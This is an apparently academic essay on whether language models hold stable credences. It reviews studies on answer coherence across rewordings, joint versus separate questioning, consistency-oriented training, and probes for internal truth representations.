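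*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on decisions described in terms of gains or of equivalent losses, with three runs of each. Answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between runs. The shift in the models' risk scores was nearly five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Random scatter would not depend on the probability in this way, so this pattern is better evidence that wording affects answers than a single gap would be. However, the prompts stated the probabilities, so the models may have believed the same thing about the outcome under both descriptions and changed only their advice.

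### Noise and persistent incoherence

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates unstable answers from lasting inconsistency in seven recent models. The test uses the law of total probability. If exactly one of several hypotheses $z$ is true, then

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z) \, P(X \mid z)$$

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt describes their past records. One source is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the plant's overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

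Potash asks a model for each of these probabilities in a separate chat, then compares its direct answer $\hat{P}(X)$ with the value $D$ that its other answers imply. The difference, or residual, is in log-odds:

$$r = \log\frac{\hat{P}(X)}{1-\hat{P}(X)} - \log\frac{D}{1-D}$$

A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. A coherent model would have a residual of zero on every item, even if its probabilities were wrong.

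For some of the items, Potash used three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The residual of item $i$ in wording $k$ is then

$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the item's true residual and $e_{ik}$ is noise. Suppose that the three wordings of one item give residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. They vary a little, but the model is clearly inconsistent. If they give 0.5, 0 and −0.5 instead, the model is unstable but has no consistent lean. Over $n$ items, the estimates are

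$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{var}_k(r_{ik}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \widehat{\langle\mu^2\rangle} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{3}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average over the three wordings. An average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance, which is why Potash subtracts it. The square root of the first estimate is the rewording noise. The square root of the second is the persistent residual, or zero if the estimate is negative.

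| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
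| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

The first column covers more items than the other two and uses only one wording, so models are best compared within a column. For the two most coherent models, the answers given differ from the implied answers by less than two percentage points on average.

Gemini and GLM have the same average residual and similar noise, but they seem to be inconsistent in different ways. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of its inconsistency. Gemini's inconsistency would remain, because its residuals scatter around values other than zero. The evidence of persistent incoherence is clear for Gemini, Haiku, DeepSeek and, to a small degree, GPT. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on only 83 comparisons.

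The persistent part is the kind of failure the incoherence view describes, although it involves related claims instead of paraphrases. It varies from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's answers would not repair it. Residuals were near zero on most problems that stated every number. They were largest when a claim combined several parts and the prompt described the sources only in words such as "usually", reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A defender of Garber's approach could say that these models had not worked out what their answers implied.

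If so, longer reasoning should make answers more coherent, as it must if the sententialist is right that the gaps close in the limit. Potash found no sign of this. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than about another, its answers were no more coherent. The two most coherent models also wrote the least. These comparisons don't test the idea directly, because Potash didn't make any model reason for longer on the same question, and a model may write more when it is having trouble.

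### What counts as noise

Potash asked each question only once in each wording, so what the table calls rewording noise includes the noise that would appear if nobody changed the wording at all. The two combine as

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$$

Noise of 0.50 could therefore come from differences of 0.40 between wordings and 0.30 between runs, or the other way round, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². Sampling could account for much of the noise. Near 50%, the forecasting system's standard deviation of 0.04 is equivalent to about 0.16 in log-odds, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's entire noise figure. The system and the questions were different, so this shows only that sampling could explain the figure. The persistent residuals aren't affected, because the formula subtracts both kinds of noise together.

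The three wordings also don't change the claim itself. "What is the probability that the plant will close?" and "How likely is it that the plant will close?" both ask about the sentence "the plant will close." Someone who thinks that credences attach to sentences can agree that a difference between the answers is noise.

Sententialists would object if a researcher applied the same method to paraphrases of the claim. Suppose a model always gives 0.70 for the active sentence about Fincher and 0.50 for the passive one, while its other answers always imply 0.60. The residuals in log-odds are 0.44 and −0.41, which average close to zero. Adjusted for two wordings, the method would yield a noise estimate of 0.60 and no persistent incoherence, even though the model would give exactly the same two answers every time. Using $\mu_i$ as the true value and counting everything else as error is justified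 only if the wordings share one underlying judgement, and sententialists deny that they do. A defender of the incoherence view would also object, because the average hides a persistent contradiction.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A researcher can test whether a shared judgement explains a model's answers, rather than assume that one does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment had produced the higher average result.

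One question asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions presented the same choices in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, to decide whether to screen when missing a case was twice as bad as screening unnecessarily, or to decide whether to take a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Anyone who wants the best expected result should screen or bet in all three cases when the probability is above one third.

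Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the model says yes to decision $j$ is then

$$\log\frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{1 - P(a_j = 1 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ above zero, so that a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

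For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second latent number for each case did not improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

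These results don't rule out some effects of wording. Because every question has its own $\alpha_j$, the predictions would still hold if a description made a model equally reluctant in every case. Correlations can stay high despite shifts of this kind. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between answers to original and paraphrased questionnaire items, yet some models' overall scores changed substantially.

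Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test, in which the three ways of describing a decision had to share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$. They estimated both values from two of the descriptions and predicted decisions under the third. The predictions were still accurate for the best models but considerably worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice described in other terms. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

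This is good evidence that a capable model's numbers are connected to its decisions, which counts against the view that they measure nothing like belief, and against dividing such a model into separate fragments for estimating, betting and deciding. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's credences are in sentences, because the kidney questions differ mainly in the task. Six of the 16 contain the words "this patient has chronic kidney disease", and the others use shorter variants or only mention screening for the disease. A sententialist could agree that the model has one credence behind all 16 answers and say that its object is the sentence "This patient has chronic kidney disease". To test this, a researcher would have to reword the claim about the patient systematically while keeping the task the same.

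A stated probability might also leave out something that affects a model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model states the same probability but makes different decisions. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of a disease. If the patients it chooses to treat are ill more often than the others, its decisions used information that the 30% didn't include. On medical tasks, such discrepancies appeared in every model family, though they were small in the strongest models.

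Researchers can also construct a number that is more stable than the model's answers. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and fits a formula that converts the totals into the correct probabilities for known cases. On new cases, paraphrasing changed the results little, but the order of the evidence still affected them. Because the formula uses correct answers from outside the model, this stability is useful for decisions but is not evidence of a stable belief. Dixon does not claim to have found the model's true belief.

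### The model or the conversation

Even if one number explains a set of answers, it may not describe the model as a whole. Goldstein suggested that whatever holds the belief might exist only for the length of a conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested how much conversations with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 differ.

They had each model reason about a case in writing five separate times, without stating a probability. Then they copied each piece of reasoning into five new conversations and asked for a probability in each. This produced 25 answers per case, in five groups that shared their reasoning. The share of the variation that comes from differences between the groups is

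$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Shared reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same patient, player or experiment. If the model had one fixed credence about the case and each answer added its own independent error, answers that shared their reasoning would be no more alike than the rest, and this share would be zero.

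Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions after one piece of reasoning from its probabilities after a different one, and the reverse. The predictions were usually still informative, so the model's beliefs in different conversations were not independent, but they were less accurate than when the decisions and probabilities followed the same reasoning. The weights seem to give a model a tendency towards certain beliefs about a case, and the model settles on a more definite belief as it reasons in each conversation.

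A person who thinks about a hard question twice may also reach two different estimates, and we wouldn't say they were two people. But a person normally remembers the earlier estimate, while a model usually starts a new conversation without it. This makes it more natural to attribute some beliefs to a conversation.

When a model reasons in writing, each chat contains its own argument, which may give two chats a reason of sorts to answer 0.70 and 0.50. This weakens the objection that they have no reason to disagree. But these arguments can't justify the difference if the active sentence gets a higher number than the passive one on average across many chats. Random differences in reasoning should average out, so the wording must be influencing either the reasoning or the answer.

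Other text in a conversation can matter more than wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared paraphrasing with changes to the context in which a developer deploys a model. The context changes shifted one model's preferences significantly in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrases did so in 10%. Preferences are not credences, but researchers who varied the wording and the surrounding context together could easily mistake one effect for the other.

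### Crossing claims, wordings and samples

To separate the views, a researcher needs many claims, several wordings of each, and repeated answers to every wording. Let $y_{iwr}$ be the log-odds of the $r$th answer about claim $i$ in wording $w$. A suitable model, with terms like those that Messing uses for test scores, is

$$y_{iwr} = m + a_i + b_w + g_{iw} + \varepsilon_{iwr}$$

The claim has effect $a_i$, and $b_w$ is the effect of a type of wording, such as the passive, on all claims alike. The most informative term is $g_{iw}$, the lasting effect of a wording on one particular claim. The remaining noise is $\varepsilon_{iwr}$. After $R$ answers, the variance specific to a claim in one wording is

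$$\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

Researchers can't separate random noise from a lasting difference between wordings if they collect only one answer per wording. Averaging 20 answers reduces noise of 0.30 to about 0.07, which is small enough to reveal a lasting difference of 0.20. A study of 200 claims in eight wordings would then need 32,000 answers per model.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, come close to this design. They wrote 24 kinds of estimation question, varied the details to make 12 questions of each kind, paraphrased these in 10 ways, and collected 25 answers to each version. In the smaller Llama models, differences in meaning explained about 20% of the variance. In the larger Llama and Gemma models, they explained about 50%, but those models' answers also varied more with paraphrasing. A small effect of wording is not enough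 to show a stable belief, because a model that gives the same answer to every question would show no effect at all. The effect of wording has to be small compared with the effect of meaning.

They asked for quantities, not probabilities, and paraphrased each question by translating it through several languages and back, which changes the wording in many ways at once. To tell the views apart, a test should change one thing at a time, such as the voice of a verb, a synonym or a name, because the views then predict different results.

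| View | What repeated answers should show |
|---|---|
| The numbers are not credences | Effects of wording change with the method of elicitation, and the numbers don't predict decisions about the same claim |
| Credences attach to sentences | Gaps between sentences last, and each sentence keeps its level when irrelevant context changes |
| The model is incoherent about one content | Gaps last even between sentences that the model recognises as equivalent |
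| Contents are finer than truth conditions | Gaps last between names that the model doesn't connect, but not between synonyms or active and passive |
| One coarse belief, unevenly expressed | Averages for all wordings of a claim come together, apart from shifts that affect every claim alike |
| Fragments | Gaps follow a few groups of wordings, and the same groups appear across many claims and tasks |

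A large and lasting $g_{iw}$ is compatible with both sententialism and the incoherence view, which differ mainly over whether it is a mistake, so more answers to the same questions will not decide between them. A researcher could instead give the model new evidence for the active sentence and measure how much its confidence in the passive one rises. If that confidence barely changes, the model is treating the two sentences as separate claims. If confidence in both rises together but the old gap remains, the model is using the evidence as though it concerned one claim, and the gap looks more like a mistake.

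If a model reasons in writing, the researcher also needs to sample several pieces of reasoning for each wording and several answers after each piece. The researcher could also place the same neutral reasoning before the active and passive questions, in separate chats. If the gap between the answers closes, the wording had been affecting how the model reasoned about the film. If the gap stays, the wording affects how the model turns its reasoning into a number, which would be easier to dismiss as an error of expression.

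## What happens when equivalent questions are asked together

Suppose a model gives the active sentence about Fincher 0.70 in one chat and the passive sentence 0.50 in another. It cannot compare the two answers because neither chat contains both. A researcher can make the comparison possible by asking both questions in one conversation. If the two numbers then agree, the model can evidently connect the questions, and the researcher still has to explain why its separate answers differ.

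### Fourteen questions about one stock

In a study of stock forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar compared asking questions separately with asking them together. Each prompt listed a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to be in a given range. They used four basic ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the one that must happen and the one that can't. They put each question to 15 models in separate sessions, for 100 stock-date pairs.

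The profit a gambler could guarantee per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If a model were inconsistent only about an event and its complement, a profit of 0.199 would mean that its probabilities for the two added up to about 1.4 or 0.6. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

The researchers then asked GPT-OSS-120B more than one question per prompt. When each prompt asked about an event and its complement, the profit fell. When they paired more loosely related events, such as two ranges that partly overlap, the profit rose. When they asked about all 14 events at once, in random order, the profit almost disappeared, and rounding could explain the rest. Extra questions therefore helped only when the model could use one answer to check another.

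GPT-OSS-120B was already the most coherent of the 15 models, so its incoherence only fell from 0.002 to almost zero. A model as incoherent as Mistral's might not improve as completely. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence may have started low because the model was counting returns. In the forecasts described earlier, it gave two separate ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, and gave the combined range 0.8167. These are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt listed 60 returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range, and it must have miscounted at least once, because 24 and 23 make 47, not 49.

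A model that counted the returns in each range would give mostly coherent answers even if it had no settled view of the stock. Consistent with this explanation, incoherence fell when the prompt stated how many returns were in each range, and rose when the prompt named the company and quoted a news headline, which a model can't take into account by counting.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. For 95% of the questions, it gave exactly the same answer all five times, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly. They conclude that randomness is not the main source of the incoherence. But a model that answers by counting would give the same answer each time, so answers may vary more when a question calls for judgement.

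Averaging is also a poor test for occasional slips. Suppose one run in five contains a miscount that allows a profit of 0.011, and the other four runs are coherent. The average profit over the runs is 0.0022. Averaging the answers first gives the same profit, because it shrinks the error to a fifth of its size. The researcher would learn more by taking the most common answer to each question and checking whether those answers are coherent.

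### Coffee, optimism and a phone battery

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast. One note read "I had coffee this morning, by the way," and another mentioned that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and from one whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

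The gut feeling could do this by pulling both answers towards the same number. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60, but the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04, so a gambler can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked. The gambler would have no guaranteed profit if the model had applied the 70% to one event and adjusted the other answer so that the two added up to 1.

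The profit depends only on the 14 answers, so if a note about coffee changes the profit, it must have changed some of those answers, even though the wording of the questions stayed the same. If these numbers are credences, wording alone doesn't determine them. A sententialist can reply that each sentence has its own credence and that the note merely disturbs it. But then we need a reason to treat the effect of the note as a disturbance and the effect of the passive voice as a real difference in belief. Someone who thinks the model has a single belief that both sentences express can treat the two effects alike.

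### Two wordings in one conversation

None of the 14 stock events is a rewording of another. Filbry and colleagues did test rewordings, along with two other kinds of related question. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B ten sets of forecasting questions for each of three rules. Extensionality covers the rewordings. Normalization requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to 100%. Monotonicity forbids giving an event a higher probability than something it implies. Gemini broke all three rules in separate conversations:

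| Rule | First question | Second question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Will courts block new restrictions on postal ballots before the 2028 election? | Will courts strike them down by then? | 30% and 35% |
| Normalization | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | Will China not do so? | 35% and 88% |
| Monotonicity | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | Will it control at least 75%? | 60% and 80% |

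For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets contained a violation. The researchers then asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers. Violations became much rarer for all three models. Gemini's answers still broke a rule in three of the 30 sets, and Gemma's in one.

The violation rates for separate conversations exaggerate the effect of wording, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation and used a setting at which a model's answers can vary by chance. A model that answered 3% half the time and 10% the other half, regardless of wording, would fail half of the extensionality tests. Monotonicity is even easier to violate, because each set has six thresholds and therefore 15 pairs of answers that must be in the right order.

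Not all the descriptions are equivalent, either. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so "strike down" should not get the higher probability. Gemini still made a mistake in giving 30% for "block" and 35% for "strike down", as did Gemma in giving 60% and 70%. Qwen gave 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down", which may be reasonable.

An earlier study, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, allowed for small differences. It tested separately asked forecasts against ten rules, using the profit that a trader could guarantee in a certain kind of automated market. For two paraphrases with probabilities $p$ and $q$, this profit is

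$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

and the pair fails if the result is at least 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Gemini's 3% and 10% for the deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan would score 0.022 and fail, while 50% and 57% would score 0.005 and pass. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks and 58% of the negation checks. Substantial gaps were therefore common in at least one model of that time.

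### Noticing that two questions match

Hacking had in mind a reasoner who must give two sentences equal credence only after learning that they are equivalent. We would expect such a reasoner to become more coherent when both sentences appear in the same conversation, as the model did, because it can then notice that they are equivalent. The loosely related pairs of stock events support this explanation, since there was little connection for the model to notice and its answers did not become more coherent.

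But Gemini has the knowledge it needs, since it can surely work out that a death toll of 1,000 has four figures. In a separate chat, it lacks only the other question's wording, which it wouldn't need if it based its answer on the conflict rather than the phrase. Two people who rely on the same estimate of the death toll will agree without comparing how their questions were worded.

Fragmentation accounts for the improvement by adding a row to the access table for conversations that include both wordings. In those conversations, the model can use the information that each wording elicits on its own. The other rows don't change, so the model's answers can still differ between separate chats. To predict anything more, a defender of fragmentation has to specify which number the model will settle on.

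In the design used by Filbry and colleagues, models gave the first probability before seeing the second question, so the second question can't have influenced it. Suppose Gemini would start with 3% for "at least 1,000 deaths" and 10% for "reach four figures", and then repeat its first answer. A conversation that begins with the first wording would give 3% for both, and one that begins with the other would give 10% for both. Each conversation would be coherent, but the two would still differ by seven percentage points.

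Reversing the order of the questions would therefore be a useful test. So would showing the model both questions before it answers either, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their full set of events. If the model gave about 6% for both wordings in either order, it would look more like a believer that had considered the evidence as a whole. If it always repeated its answer to whichever question came first, it would seem to be only avoiding an open contradiction.

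Sententialists can accept the improvement too. On their view, the model starts with a credence in each sentence, infers one sentence from the other when it is given both, and revises a credence to fit. A person with separate beliefs in the two sentences might do the same. Still, the revision is awkward for a sententialist who sees nothing wrong with the original 0.70 and 0.50. If the model drops the difference as soon as it is given both sentences, without new evidence about the film, it treats the difference as a mistake, which is how the incoherence view describes it.

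### Answers that only add up

People who doubt that a model's outputs are credences can explain all this without mentioning belief. Training text contains many tables in which percentages add up to 100, and a model can produce another. It only has to choose probabilities for three of the four ranges of stock returns, because the four must add up to 1 and the other ten answers are sums of them. If it picks 0.15, 0.35 and 0.30 for the first three ranges, the fourth must get 0.20, and "a fall of any size" must get 0.50. A model that can add can therefore give coherent answers without having a view about the stock. Paraphrases are easier still, because the model only has to copy its earlier answer.

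In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues built a simple program that turns each question into a paraphrase or a negation, asks GPT-4o-mini both versions separately, and returns a coherent compromise between the two answers. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

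Averaging a model's answers to paraphrased questions may not produce one stable probability. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that assigns 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each version's probability with the next one's gives 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so the two still differ by 0.1.

Measuring accuracy can show whether more consistent forecasts also reflect better judgement. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a system built on GPT-5.1 that searched the web and forecast each event separately. For every event, they added related ones, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% as well as by at least 1%. They then compared several ways of reconciling the forecasts. The table shows how inconsistency and the Brier score changed, where a lower Brier score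 means more accurate forecasts. The inconsistency measure covers sets of events of which exactly one must happen, including pairs made up of an event and its complement.

| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A language model without special training reconciles the forecasts | −100% | +4.0% |
| A formula moves them to a nearby coherent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| The system averages ten forecasts of the same event | −42% | −6.6% |
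| A trained model reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −86% | −9.3% |

The untrained model's results support the sceptics. Its probabilities added up perfectly, but its forecasts got worse. This is compatible with the accuracy argument for coherence, under which moving to the nearest coherent credences guarantees a better total score, but picking just any coherent set does not. That total also includes the related questions, while these scores cover only the original ones.

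The trained model's consistency is harder to explain as adjusting answers to fit one another, because it revised one forecast at a time and could not see its other revised answers. Its training did penalise inconsistency, which accounts for some of the agreement. But when Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning and left the forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on the reasoning, so the model must have used it for more than making its forecasts consistent.

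This result also suggests that two chats with the same weights can have a good reason to disagree, as two bookmakers do when they know different things. A forecasting system that searches the web separately for each question may find different articles and reach different conclusions. Some of its incoherence then comes from differences in evidence, and asking the questions together helps because the answers can draw on the same articles. Differences in evidence can't be the full explanation for the stock forecasts, where every session about a given stock had the same 60 returns.

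A researcher could run a similar test without any training by showing a model both wordings of a question but asking for a probability for only one, then asking for the other in a new chat. Each chat would contain only one answer, so the model would have no visible numbers to reconcile. If the two answers were still closer together than when the model sees only one wording, then seeing the other wording would have affected the judgement itself.

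### Training on separate questions

When a model answers two questions in separate chats, it can't compare its answers to make them agree. Training that closes the gap between such answers must therefore change how the network responds to each question alone. Dragonevskiy closed the gap for claims in two question formats by adding the gambler's penalty to training. Dragonevskiy later used the penalty to train Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one Russian phrase for negation and tested it on another, meaning "it is false that". The typical guaranteed profit on the second phrase was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty.

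The profit was almost zero on the phrase used in training. So the model had learned something about negation that carried over to new words, though a small part of it still depended on the phrase. If the model had an independent credence in every sentence, there would be no reason to expect so much to carry over.

Training can also connect two ways of measuring a probability. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They told it the chances for only half of the coins. For the rest, the model's simulated flips landed heads at roughly the right rate, but the chances it stated predicted that rate poorly. Fragmentation describes cases like this, in which information is available for one task but not for another.

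They then rewarded the model for stating chances that predicted its own flips. The model always stated the chances and flipped the coins in separate contexts. They trained it on 40 of the remaining 50 coins and kept ten for testing. On those ten, the fit between stated chances and simulated frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The model had become better at reporting information it could previously use only for flipping.

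Models can also be trained in the other direction, so that their joint answers agree with their separate ones. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes models that decide whether a case satisfies a whole set of rules. The training rewards a decision about the whole set when it fits the model's earlier answers about each rule alone. The researchers first tried fine-tuning on consistent examples, but the results tended not to carry over to new cases. Their reward uses the separate answers as the standard, so it would preserve any mistakes in them.

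Training can sometimes make a model more consistent without rewarding consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, rewarding it for accurate answers and well-judged probabilities. The model's long-term forecasts also became much more consistent with one another. Such an improvement may not extend to every consistency rule. A model could start giving more similar probabilities to two wordings of a question, while its probabilities for that question and its opposite get further from adding up to 100%.

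## Whether models encode truth independently of wording

A model might encode the same judgement of the claim about Fincher whether the question is active or passive, yet answer 0.70 to one version and 0.50 to the other. The difference would then arise only when the network turns that judgement into a reply. Answers alone can't rule this out, so researchers look inside the network for a state that marks a claim as true or false and stays the same when the wording changes. They usually use a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

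### How a probe works

In every layer, the network updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the last word of "Fincher directed Fight Club" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers run many true and false statements through the network and save this last vector from a chosen layer. The probe then learns to tell from the vectors alone which statements are true. A linear probe computes the score

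$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the vector and training sets the weights $w$ and $b$. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the active sentence produced (2, 5) while the passive one produced (2, −1). If the probe had learned $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, both sentences would score 0.88, because the probe would ignore the second number. A network can therefore register that a sentence is passive and still encode the same verdict on it.

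Researchers often report a probe's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A probe's score is not a credence, because the probe is trained to match the labels "true" and "false". If a model had a credence of 0.7 in every true statement and 0.3 in every false one, a good probe would still output nearly 1 for the true statements and nearly 0 for the false ones. AUC can also miss a constant effect of wording. If every passive sentence scored 0.2 lower than its active version, the AUC could still be perfect when calculated separately for active and passive sentences.

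### Four standards for a belief

A probe that separates true from false statements may not have found beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, each of which an internal representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects the model should know about. Coherence requires the readings to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires one way of reading the representation to work across different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering a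 vector so that it encodes "false" instead of "true" and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

Meeting one standard is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is well settled, and among those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe for one of those properties would be just as accurate as a probe for truth. It could also be coherent, since the statements most Westerners believe may form a consistent set too.

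A sententialist would reject the part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement that concerns rewording. They leave some room for this view, saying in a footnote that a model's attitudes might be toward sentences or propositions, and suggesting research on how a model itself represents possibilities. Their main reason for the requirement is practical, since they want to measure what a model believes about the world. They therefore consider a measurement unreliable if it changes with superficial features of the sentence.

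### Probes that fail on negated sentences

In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. The original training statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein negated a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes may have learned whether the things in a sentence belong together. They would then classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true because Paris and France belong together.

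*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this failure. In layers 4 to 10 of a network, probes trained on simple affirmative facts had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions. They ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one, so reversing their rankings would have separated the two almost perfectly. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts also worked on negations. The early layers may encode which things go together before later layers factor in "not".

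*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. A probe's failure on negated sentences may therefore depend on the layer and the model, and doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of truth.

### Truth in unfamiliar text

A probe trained on one kind of sentence may fail on another because of a limitation in the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered version of their statements. If the new probe also does badly, true and false statements are less clearly separated in the model's vectors.

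They tested ten open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took material from a set of simple true-or-false statements and three question-answering tests, then altered it by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating it, translating it into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. Their three methods were a linear probe, a small neural network probe, and P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

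To estimate how unlike the training data a text was, they used perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens with string probability $P$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = P^{-1/N}$$

If every token has a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity, whatever its length. The training data of the OLMo models is public, so Haller and colleagues could check the measure against it. Statements made of word sequences common in that data tended to have lower perplexity.

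On the simple statements, all three methods began with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Separability fell as perplexity rose, as it did with most other models and tests. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity for the neural-network probe, where a more negative number means a steeper fall.

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
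| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
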